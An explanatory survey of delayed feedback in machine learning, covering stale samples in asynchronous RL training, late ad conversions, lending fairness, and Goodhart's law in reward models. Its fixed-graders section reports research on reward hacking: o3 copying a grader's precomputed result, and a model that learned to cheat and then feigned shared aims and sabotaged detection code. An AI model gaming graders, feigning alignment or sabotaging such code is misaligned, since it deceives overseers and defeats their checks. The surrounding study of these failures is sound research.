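The numerical boundary does not apply to every model. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, sending new parameters to the copy either after every update or after every eight. With the longer interval, a benchmark score peaked at about 0.34 and then fell to 0.14 by step 449. The Llama models collapsed within 32 updates at the same interval and learning rate. Yang and colleagues also note that the interval is only a rough guide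 to how far the answers differ from what the current model would write. The generating and training software can assign different probabilities to the same token even when their parameters are identical.

Huang and colleagues attribute the collapse to a few heavily weighted answers rather than to a drift. They track the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the answers' weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. Eight answers with equal weights have an effective sample size of 8, but if one has a weight of 8 and the others have a weight of 1, it is about 3.2. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on answers up to ten updates old, the effective sample size fell sharply before the marks did.

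This explanation does not rule out a drift, because the training methods differed. Huang and colleagues weighted whole answers and capped the weights at 8, so a single answer could still dominate a batch. GRPO clips each token's ratio separately, which reduces that risk but leaves more of the bias that could cause a drift.

### Corrections and their costs

The simplest corrections are to update the copy more often, which can leave machines waiting again, or to lower the learning rate, which slows progress. If a developer quadruples the interval between updates to the copy and has to quarter the learning rate, training may need about four times as many steps. That could easily cancel the speedup, which was a factor of 1.4 to 2.5 in the three comparisons by Huang and colleagues.

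Developers can also discard old answers. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the staleness an answer gains while a copy of the model is writing it from the staleness it gains while waiting to be used. Suppose a copy writes half of an answer with version 10 of the model and half with version 14, and the trainer uses it at version 17. The answer is on average 2 versions out of date when it is finished, and waiting adds 3 more. Waiting is easier to avoid, because leaving an answer in a queue does not speed up training.

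Their method, PACE, rejects answers when the queue grows too long. If 150 answers are waiting and the target is 100, it aims to reject a third. Rejecting the oldest would remove many long answers to hard problems, so PACE gives less weight to the time spent writing an answer if the current model still assigns similar probabilities to its early part. In tests on mathematics problems, PACE matched ordinary training with 47.1% less chip time. However, it wastes the computing power spent on discarded answers and requires some extra work to check the probabilities.

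Xu and colleagues instead alter the update. Their method, GAC, compares each correction with the previous one. If the two point in somewhat similar directions, it shrinks the part they share, and if they are very similar, it skips the update. With a staleness of 16, Qwen3-8B averaged 53.7% on seven mathematics benchmarks with GAC, compared with 48.0% without it and 53.8% with fresh answers. GAC needs memory to store one extra set of corrections, and it may also suppress useful progress. Song and colleagues found that consecutive updates can also align early in stable runs, while the marks are rising.

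Yang and colleagues' method, SAT, is a narrower option that tightens the limits on token ratios only where the old and current models differ most, for up to a tenth of the tokens in each batch. With eight updates between copies, it raised the best score on a 2024 mathematics contest from 33.1% to 34.8% in their strongest set-up. The contest has only 30 problems, so the gain is about half a problem. Because SAT compares each token with the rest of its batch, it restricts some tokens even when all the answers are fairly recent.

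Huang and colleagues' method, VCPO, lowers the learning rate when a few answers dominate. If the effective sample size falls to a quarter of its usual value, the learning rate halves. VCPO also changes the baseline that it subtracts from each mark, giving more weight to the answers that would move the model most. The baseline change makes each update take 19% longer and use 14% more memory. VCPO kept training stable with answers up to 128 updates old, but the time saved stopped growing by ten updates, so developers have little reason to accept such long delays.

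## Outcomes that arrive late

Even a learning system that updates instantly has to wait for outcomes. A shopper may buy a coat a week after clicking on an advertisement for it, and a borrower may default two years after taking out a loan. Until then, the record looks the same as if the purchase or default were never going to happen.

Advertising platforms face this problem because many advertisers pay only for conversions, meaning purchases or other actions they have specified. The platform uses a model to predict the chance of a conversion, then multiplies it by the advertiser's price to decide how much to bid to show the ad. If it trains the model before all the conversions have arrived, it counts some successful clicks as failures. Researchers call these clicks fake negatives, and statisticians say that their outcomes are censored. If 10% of clicks lead to a purchase and half of those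 purchases arrive after training, a model that ignores the delay will estimate a rate of 5%.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction*, report how long purchases took on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and in a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo:

| Time since the click | Purchases made by then, Taobao | Purchases made by then, Criteo |
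|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 61% | 42% |
| 12 hours | 74% | 56% |
| 1 day | 78% | 61% |
| 3 days | 85% | 71% |
| 7 days | 91% | 81% |
| 30 days | 100% | 100% |

With Criteo's delays and steady traffic, training data from the past week's clicks would include about 70% of the eventual purchases, so a true purchase rate of 10% would look like 7%.

The error also differs between products. Expensive goods tend to have longer delays between click and purchase, as Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021) note in *Real Negatives Matter*. Suppose 10% of clicks on a sofa and 6% of clicks on a phone case lead to a purchase, but only 40% of the sofa purchases are recorded before training, compared with 90% of the phone case purchases. The model learns rates of 4% and 5.4%, so it wrongly ranks the phone case above the sofa.

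### Estimating the purchases still to come

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, added a second model that predicts the delay. It assumes that delays follow an exponential curve, so the chance of seeing no purchase t days after a click is

(1 − p) + p·e^(−λt)

Here p is the chance that the click ever leads to a purchase, and 1/λ is the average delay. The first term covers people who will never buy, and the second covers people who will buy but have not yet. The chance that a click without a purchase will still lead to one is the second term divided by the sum. If p is 10% and half of all purchases arrive within three days, this chance falls from 10% at the time of the click to 5.3% after three days and 1.4% after nine. A click without a purchase therefore counts little as a failure at first and almost fully once it is old.

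Both p and λ depend on the features of the click, and the method estimates them jointly by finding the values that make the recorded data most probable. They are difficult to separate when all the clicks are recent. After one day, for example, a 10% purchase rate with an average delay of 20 days and a 20% rate with an average delay of 40 days both produce purchases from about 0.49% of clicks.

The exponential curve can also be wrong. A single curve that matched Taobao's first half hour would put practically every purchase within 12 hours, but 26% take longer. Letting the average delay vary between clicks helps. However, *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that delays often fit no standard family of curves and can change over time.

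### Fresh data or complete data

The simplest alternative is to wait before labelling a click. With Criteo's delays, waiting one day captures 61% of purchases and waiting 30 days captures all of them, but after a 30-day wait the newest training data are a month old and contain nothing about new campaigns. Training on clicks alone avoids most of the wait, but clicks are only a proxy for sales.

*Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Tejani and colleagues, 2019) deals with predicting ad clicks, which can also arrive late. Instead of waiting, Ktena and colleagues immediately recorded every ad shown as a failure, then added a second copy, marked as a success, if the user clicked. Later researchers applied the same method to purchases. At a 10% purchase rate, 100 clicks produce 100 failures and 10 successes. Successes make up only 9.1%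 of the records, but dividing successes by failures recovers the 10%. In a live test on click prediction, revenue per thousand ad requests was 55% higher with this method than with uncorrected training. That is a large gain, but over a weak baseline, and it does not show how the method compares with a well-chosen wait.

The arithmetic also depends on steady traffic, because the purchases that arrive today come from earlier clicks. If traffic has doubled since then, the same 10 successes arrive alongside 200 failures, and the estimate falls to 5%.

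Once the deadline for counting purchases has passed, Gu and colleagues also add a second copy of each click that did not lead to a purchase. Every click then appears twice, so buyers are not over-represented. They report that the method raised conversion rates by over 6% in several parts of Alibaba's advertising system.

Another approach is to correct the labels directly. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction*, train a second model to estimate the chance that a click without a purchase will still lead to one. Suppose 5 of 100 clicks have led to purchases so far, and each of the other 95 has a 5.3% chance of doing so. Counting each of the 95 as 0.053 of a purchase adds about 5, which restores the total to about 10. Wang and colleagues prove that this correction is right on average if the second model is perfect.

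The second model is trained by pretending that data collection stopped at an earlier date and checking which clicks without a purchase by then led to one later. Purchases made after the real end of data collection are still missing, so the correction has a milder form of the same problem.

A well-chosen waiting period is hard to beat. *Follow the Prophet* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2021) compared several methods on three advertising datasets, and only its own method did better than the best waiting period. That method trains predictors with different waits and learns how much weight to give each one for a particular click. For only 9% of clicks in the Criteo data, the predictor with a one-day wait came closest to a model trained on complete data, while those with waits of 14, 21 and 30 days each came closest for about a quarter. Complete labels therefore seem to have mattered more than freshness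 on that dataset. The comparison did not include the methods of Gu and colleagues or Wang and colleagues.

### When the error feeds on itself

In steady traffic, missing purchases cause a constant error. A platform that estimates a purchase rate of 5% per click instead of 10% bids half as much and wins fewer clicks, but the same share of purchases is missing from those clicks, so it estimates 5% again. If the bid is so low that the ad no longer appears, the platform gets no new data and the error can become permanent, just as a bank never sees repayments from people it refused.

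For the loop to oscillate, bids must also change the share of recent clicks in the training data. Suppose, as an illustration, that 10% of clicks lead to a purchase, and half of the purchases come in the week of the click and half in the week after. Each week the platform retrains on the last two weeks of clicks. At a steady 1,000 clicks a week, it estimates a purchase rate of 7.5%.

A holiday then raises traffic to 1,500 clicks for one week. Recent clicks now make up 60% of the training data instead of half, so the predicted rate falls to 7%. The platform bids less and gets fewer clicks the next week. By then the holiday purchases have arrived and recent clicks are a smaller share of the data, so the prediction rises to over 8% and bids go up again. Whether these swings die out depends on how strongly traffic responds to bids:

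| Clicks in week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1% higher bid brings 1% more clicks | 1,500 | 933 | 1,078 | 976 | 1,016 | 993 |
| A 1% higher bid brings about 4% more clicks | 1,500 | 759 | 1,515 | 625 | 1,680 | 516 |

For small disturbances, the swings grow if a 1% change in the bid changes traffic by more than 3%, which could happen in an auction where rival bids are close together. If the platform waited for complete labels, it would estimate 10% regardless of traffic, and this loop would disappear. The instability here comes from using labels before they are complete, unlike in the previous section, where it came from delays in applying corrections.

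The studies above do not show whether real advertising systems oscillate like this. Li and colleagues replayed logged data, so their models' predictions could not affect later traffic. The live tests came closer to reproducing this feedback, but an average gain in revenue or conversions does not show whether bids were swinging. To find out, a platform could compare its bids with the share of recent clicks in its training data over several weeks.

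### What delay costs when nothing reacts

When the learner's choices do not affect future outcomes, late feedback slows learning but need not cause instability. Theorists measure the slowdown by regret, the learner's extra loss compared with the best fixed choice. Gu and colleagues cite a result by Joulani et al. that delay adds to regret when outcomes follow fixed probabilities, but multiplies it when outcomes can form any sequence, even one chosen to mislead the learner.

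With fixed probabilities, a delay of 99 rounds adds roughly 99 rounds' worth of mistakes, however long the learner runs. For arbitrary sequences, a learner can run 100 copies of itself that take turns, so each copy gets its feedback before its next turn. Without delay, a typical guarantee is that regret over T rounds grows like √T. Each copy plays T/100 rounds, so its regret grows like √(T/100), and the total for all 100 copies grows like 10√T. The learner needs 100 times as many rounds to reach the same average regret, but the average still shrinks towards zero.

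*IGT-OMD* (Amoh, Parker and Marrero, 2026) proves a similar bound for models whose forecasts feed into a second calculation that chooses an action, such as a delivery route. Regret grows like √(T·σ), where σ is the largest number of outcomes awaited at once. If the second calculation is inexact, regret also includes a term proportional to T, so the resulting error persists however long the learner runs.

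These guarantees require a suitable learning rate. The method in *IGT-OMD* takes smaller steps when more outcomes are outstanding, and a learner whose steps are too large can still cross the stability threshold described in the previous section. Amoh and colleagues tested stability separately on a standard control problem. The largest stable learning rate was the same at every delay for their method, but fell by a factor of up to 9.3 for methods that ignored the second calculation.

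### Loans that change the borrower

Lending is different because the decision changes the person as well as the record. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study this with a model that follows credit scores for one step. In their main example, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. Someone who gets no loan keeps the same score. If the chance of repayment is ρ, the expected change is

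75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

If a default lowers a borrower's credit score by twice as much as repayment raises it, a loan raises the expected score only when the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs a repayment chance of at least 80% to break even. Because 80% is above two thirds, lending purely for profit cannot lower a group's average score in this model.

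A fairness rule can push lending past that point. Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 members. Four sets of 20 have repayment chances of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, and the last 20 have even lower chances. The bank lends to the likeliest repayers first:

| Members who get loans | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20 (most profitable) | +10.5 |
| 40 | +12 |
| 60 | +4.5 |
| 80 | −12 |

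If the bank lends to 80% of the other group and a rule requires it to match that rate for this group, the rule looks fair on the day of the decision, but this group's average score later falls by 12 points. At 60%, this group still gains, but less than it would have without the rule.

Liu and colleagues prove that equal lending rates cause this kind of harm when the bank would otherwise lend to a larger share of the advantaged group, lending to the disadvantaged group at that higher rate would lower its scores, and the disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the population. The group's size matters because equalising the rates by lending more to a small group is cheaper for the bank than doing so by lending less to a large one.

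Another rule, equal opportunity, requires that, among people who would repay, the bank lends to the same share of each group. Neither rule is better in every setting. Equal opportunity can avoid the harm in some cases but cause it in others, and it can even lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it only sought profit.

Liu and colleagues tested the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, estimating repayment rates from whether people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times as much, equal lending rates did not lower it, because the bank lent more cautiously to everyone. Equal opportunity did not lower it in either case. The scores and repayment rates came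 from real data, but the score changes of +75 points for repayment and −150 for default were assumptions, so the experiment shows only what could happen to such a population.

The case for fairness rules is stronger if the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, because it then lends the group too little to begin with. Liu and colleagues also propose directly maximising the group's average score after lending, within a limit on lost profit. In the example above, the bank would lend to 40 people if it could afford to.

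The model becomes a feedback loop if the new scores determine the next loans. *FairSense* (2025) describes how a lender that treats two groups equally at first can become unfair as one group's scores fall. The strength of the loop depends on the lending cut-off and on how much a default lowers a score.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that the delayed effect can also favour fairer lending. Suppose a default costs the lender 5 and a repaid loan earns 1, so a loan to a borrower with an 83% chance of repaying breaks even on average. If the borrower repays and their higher score corresponds to a 90% chance of repaying next time, a second loan earns 0.4 on average. The lender can refuse a second loan to those who default, so the first loan is worth about 0.33 in later profit.

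Their simulation of 500,000 applicants used a fairness weight, from 0 to 1, to set how much the worse-off group's rejection rate counted relative to the lender's losses. With the same gain and penalty as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, every weight below about 0.19 was a poor choice, because a higher weight would have made either the lender or the worse-off group better off without harming the other. At 0.19, the cut-off score for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the cut-off for White applicants did not change.

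The benefit depended on how the lender pursued fairness. When the lender aimed to shrink the gap between the groups, it also refused more White applicants. They made up 88% of the population, and the lost profit outweighed the gain from lending to more Black applicants. Like Liu and colleagues, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed how scores would change and followed the changes for only one step, so neither study shows where repeated lending would settle.

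A lender's later gain can also come from harm to borrowers. In another simulation, defaulting lowered applicants' scores but repaying did not raise them. Lending to more Black applicants then reduced their average chance of repaying, yet the lender's decisions became more accurate, because it was easier to correctly refuse applicants whose scores had fallen after a default. This apparent improvement disappeared when Valdrighi and colleagues measured the lender's profit instead of its accuracy.

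## Over-optimising a proxy measure

In the last of those simulations, accuracy was a misleading measure of the lender's success even though nobody was trying to raise it. The gap between a measure and its purpose matters far more when a system is trained on the measure, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including behaviour that the measure scores too highly.

The British economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in a 1975 article on monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people trying to use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the popular version to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

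Over-optimisation makes the real objective worse, which neither version covers. This is more serious than a measure ceasing to be informative, because in that case the objective can keep the gains it has already made.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together:

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
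|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | A basketball team drafts players on height alone |
| Extremal | High scores lie outside the range where the measure tracked the goal | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
| Causal | Acting on the measure breaks its link to the goal | A teacher who wants pupils to learn raises their grades instead |
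| Adversarial | Other people exploit the measure for their own ends | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019). The cobra story is set in colonial India and may not be true.

The regressional mechanism affects every inexact measure. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the result:

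expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 10 has an expected quality of 5. Expected quality is lower than the score, but it still rises with the score. For quality to fall as the score rises, there must be another mechanism or a different kind of error. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths that people usually see, so a model of their preferences learns to score longer answers higher. Training then pushes answers far beyond that range, where extra length no longer helps.

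Choosing from a fixed set of candidates is enough to produce the regressional and extremal mechanisms. The causal mechanism requires someone to intervene in the world, and the adversarial one requires other people or systems that respond to the measure.

### A good correlation that fails at the top

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. A language model answers a prompt in one of three ways:

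| Answer | Frequency | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, which is strongest in the bad answer. Suppose a developer draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. The bad answer wins whenever it appears, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The mediocre answer wins only if all n answers are mediocre, with probability 0.49ⁿ. The good answer wins the rest of the time, so the average true quality is

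0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

| Answers drawn | Chance of keeping the bad one | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Quality peaks when the developer chooses from four answers. By 19, it is no better than taking the first answer, and at 100 it is much worse.

Across the model's ordinary answers, the proxy has a high correlation with true quality, at 0.88. This is because 98% of those answers are good or mediocre, and the proxy correctly ranks the good ones above the mediocre ones. Bad answers are so rare that they hardly affect the correlation. Best-of-n sampling, however, selects only from roughly the top 1/n of answers by proxy score. Once n is large, the choice is nearly always between a good answer and a bad one, and the proxy always scores the bad one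 higher. A test on ordinary answers would therefore reveal the problem only if it closely examined the answers with the highest proxy scores.

### Reward models and an experiment from 2022

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers often train a reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher. The gap between two scores usually gives the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, so a gap of 1 means a 73% chance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developers then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

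To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know how far training has moved the language model. They often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ new probability × log(new probability / old probability)

The sum runs over all possible answers. KL is zero if the model has not changed, and large if the new model often writes answers that the old one would almost never write. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n−1)/n, which is 0.64 for 4 answers, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000.

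Gao and colleagues needed more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Then they optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

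The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of KL, two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β describes the later damage. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to the extremal mechanism. They fitted the best-of-n formula on samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

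The formulas show how differently the two methods behave past the peak. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For illustration, if α is 1 and β is 0.25:

| Answers drawn | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Few developers would draw 24 million answers to one prompt, but it is far easier to train for too long by accident. In reinforcement learning, the distance d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, and under the formula the gains fall back to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which they peak. A run that peaked at step 1,000 would therefore have lost all its gains by about step 2,700.

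Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage from over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller model's.

These coefficients come from 2022 models and provide little evidence of the effect's size today. The experiment also leaves out the errors of human judges, because it treated the gold model's scores as the truth. Its lasting contribution is a way to measure the gap between a proxy and the judgements it is based on.

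### When over-optimisation is harmless, limited or severe

The three-answer example shows what a single rare error can do. The general theory concerns how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger, a property of the error's "tail". Bell curves have light tails, so very large errors practically never occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an error falls with its size more slowly than any exponential curve.

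Suppose the quality of answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each answer's score equals its quality, except that a fault adds 20 points to one answer in 10,000 at random. Among the top 1% of scores, only about one answer in 100 has the extra points, and the average quality is about 2.6. Among the top 0.01%, nearly every answer has them, and the average quality is about 0, the same as for an answer picked at random.

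*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this happens in the limit when the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality. If the error is independent but its tail is light enough, choosing ever higher scores instead raises quality without limit, provided quality has no upper bound.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through several combinations:

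| True goal | Error | As selection gets stricter, the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Heavy-tailed (power law) | Rises, then falls back to its original average |
| Tail much heavier than the error's | Power law | Keeps rising |
| No lower limit | Heaviest tail where the goal is worst | Can fall without limit |

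Goodhart's law is called weak when further optimisation of the measure is useless, and strong when it is harmful. The case of a bounded goal and a power-law error gives a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. If the correlation between measure and goal is ρ, one should keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, which is about half at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

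The rule is very cautious when large errors are uncommon. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, a measure with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative until selection reaches about one candidate in 50 billion. Under the rule, at least 54% of answers would be kept in Gans's example, but quality kept improving until only the best of four was kept. A correlation is therefore of little use for setting a limit without some knowledge of the largest errors.

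Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Independence is unlikely for a reward model, since a trick that earns undeserved points may also make the answer worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They call the outcome benign when goal and error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, because the goal still rises without limit even though its correlation with the measure among the top candidates shrinks to zero.

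In the other case, large errors occur mostly when the goal is low, and errors with a lighter tail do more harm, contrary to the usual advice that they are safer. The expected goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the minimum score and b is larger for lighter tails. Doubling m therefore divides the expected goal by 4 if b is 3, and by 16 if b is 5.

All these results describe what happens in the limit, but many real scores have a maximum. In Gans's example the proxy never exceeds 0.64, so it has no tail in this sense, but quality still falls by more than a third. For a bounded score, such as the pass mark from a program that checks answers, the danger depends on which answers get the top score and how easily training can reach them.

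### Why reinforcement learning can turn a gain into a loss

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give a geometric explanation that does not depend on tails. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and the total reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates. Training on a proxy moves the policy through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

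For example, a tutoring program might have ten minutes per pupil. Each minute of explanation adds 2 points of real learning and 1 point on a test, while each minute of drill adds 1 point of learning and 2 on the test. A program trained on test scores at first adds one minute of explanation for every two of drill, because that raises the score fastest.

| Stage | Explanation | Drill | Test score | Real learning |
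|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 min | 0 min | 0 | 0 |
| Time runs out | 3.3 min | 6.7 min | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| End of training | 0 min | 10 min | 20 | 10 |

While there is spare time, test scores and real learning improve together. Once that time runs out, the program can raise the score only by replacing explanation with drill, and each minute replaced lowers learning by one point. The two goals conflict when resources are scarce, even though the test hasn't changed and there is no rare fault or extreme error.

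Karwowski and colleagues looked for such declines in 30,400 small simulated tasks, including grid worlds and random decision problems. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with an unrelated one in varying proportions. The true reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of cases. This shows that the pattern can occur in tasks that weren't designed to produce it, but the percentage depends on the mix of tasks and proxies and is not an estimate for real systems.

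Their account also suggests when to stop training. If the developer doesn't know the true reward but knows that its direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's, a step is certain to help only if its angle to the proxy is less than 90° − θ. In the tutoring example θ is 37°, so the limit is 53°. Replacing explanation with drill is a step at 72° to the proxy, which is over the limit, so training should stop when the time runs out.

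Stopping early can mean missing out on further reward. If only drill had mattered, the true reward would also have been within 37° of the proxy, and continuing would have raised it from 6.7 to 10. In the tests by Karwowski and colleagues, stopping early avoided the decline but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average.

### Penalties, early stopping and several reward models

The standard protection in RLHF is a KL penalty. Instead of the reward alone, training maximises

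average reward − λ × KL

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(score/λ) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In Gans's three-answer example, a λ of 0.05 raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.86. At 0.005 the bad answer dominates and quality falls to 0.55. The penalty works if the developer chooses the right strength, but the proxy score doesn't reveal it, because that score is higher at the weaker setting.

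Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given KL, a model trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without it, but no better gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds generally, a developer could get the same benefit by saving copies of the model during training and having people compare them. With either method, the developer needs some judgements that do not come from the proxy.

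A KL penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t², so one answer in a million scores above 1,000. Raising that share to 1% adds at least 10 points to the model's average score, at a KL of only 0.08. Raising the share of answers that score above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, at a KL of only 0.00015. The average reward can therefore rise by any amount while the KL stays close to zero. With a light tail, where the chance of a score above t is e^(−t), the same 10-point gain requires a KL of about 10, however high the targeted scores are.

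Kwa and colleagues prove the general result, but it shows only that such models exist, and ordinary training may never find one. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of one, Starling 7B-alpha, roughly followed a bell curve on chatbot-written text, but the results on random token strings were ambiguous. They then searched deliberately for high-scoring strings, but even the best one, used in 1% of answers, would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02 at a KL divergence of about 13.

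The light-tailed scores are reassuring about those two reward models, but they do not prove that the errors are light-tailed, and the errors are probably not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty cannot fully explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

Another option is to train several reward models and trust an answer only if they all score it highly. Suppose each of three reward models overrates 2% of bad answers, and the developer uses the lowest of the three scores. If the models' errors are independent, only 8 in a million bad answers will be overrated. If all three models overrate the same answers, the rate will still be 2%.

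Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles of reward models nearly eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling and, with a small KL penalty, in reinforcement learning. Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced the problem without eliminating it, because their members shared some errors. Ensembles worked better when their members' training differed from the start rather than only in the last stage.

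### Current methods and fixed graders

Over-optimisation can also occur when a program replaces the learned reward model, as with the faulty checker described earlier that passed any answer containing "python". In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used GRPO to train the open model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a simpler scoring program. It counted only citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was right.

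| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a readable yes or no | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct among those responses | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The proxy score climbed steadily during training while accuracy collapsed, and a small KL penalty did not prevent this. Nearly all the lost accuracy came from responses that never gave an answer. The model was supposed to put its answer at the end, but the score kept rewarding length beyond the 256-token generation limit, and most responses were cut off before they reached the answer.

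The results therefore do not show that the model got worse at legal reasoning, because it was already close to guessing. The 65.7% comes from only about 35 responses, and in a smaller test the equivalent figure fell to one correct answer out of five. The results also do not show whether the model had learned to avoid committing to an answer or had run out of space. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle this. The proxy was also much cruder than anything a company would knowingly use, so the size of the collapse is little evidence about commercial models.

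An extra check would not necessarily have caught the problem. Sahoo and Shenk tested whether the case names in the trained model's responses had a plausible form, and every name they extracted passed. Such a check cannot show whether a case exists, and adding it to the score would have created another proxy.

Commercial models have exploited much better graders. The testing organisation METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks. In a task that asked for a faster program, o3 found the correct result that the grader had already computed and returned it as its own. On another set of tasks the rate was below 1%. METR thought o3 cheated more on the research tasks because they let it see how the scoring worked. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

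Reward hacking may also affect a model's behaviour in other situations. In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also became more likely to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases.

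Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. It worked better to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests that the harm came partly from what the model learned to associate with cheating, and not just from the high scores. The researchers chose tasks that were open to cheating and told the model how to cheat, so the study shows that cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour but doesn't estimate how often it does.

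### When the measure starts to learn

All the over-optimisation described so far can happen against a fixed measure, with no feedback loop through the world. Retraining the measure adds a loop. If developers collect new human comparisons of the language model's latest answers and use them to update the reward model, the language model's output affects its own later rewards. This loop can correct errors in the reward model. For example, if the reward model overrates length and the language model starts to write very long answers, people mark those answers down, and the next reward model learns to give them lower scores.

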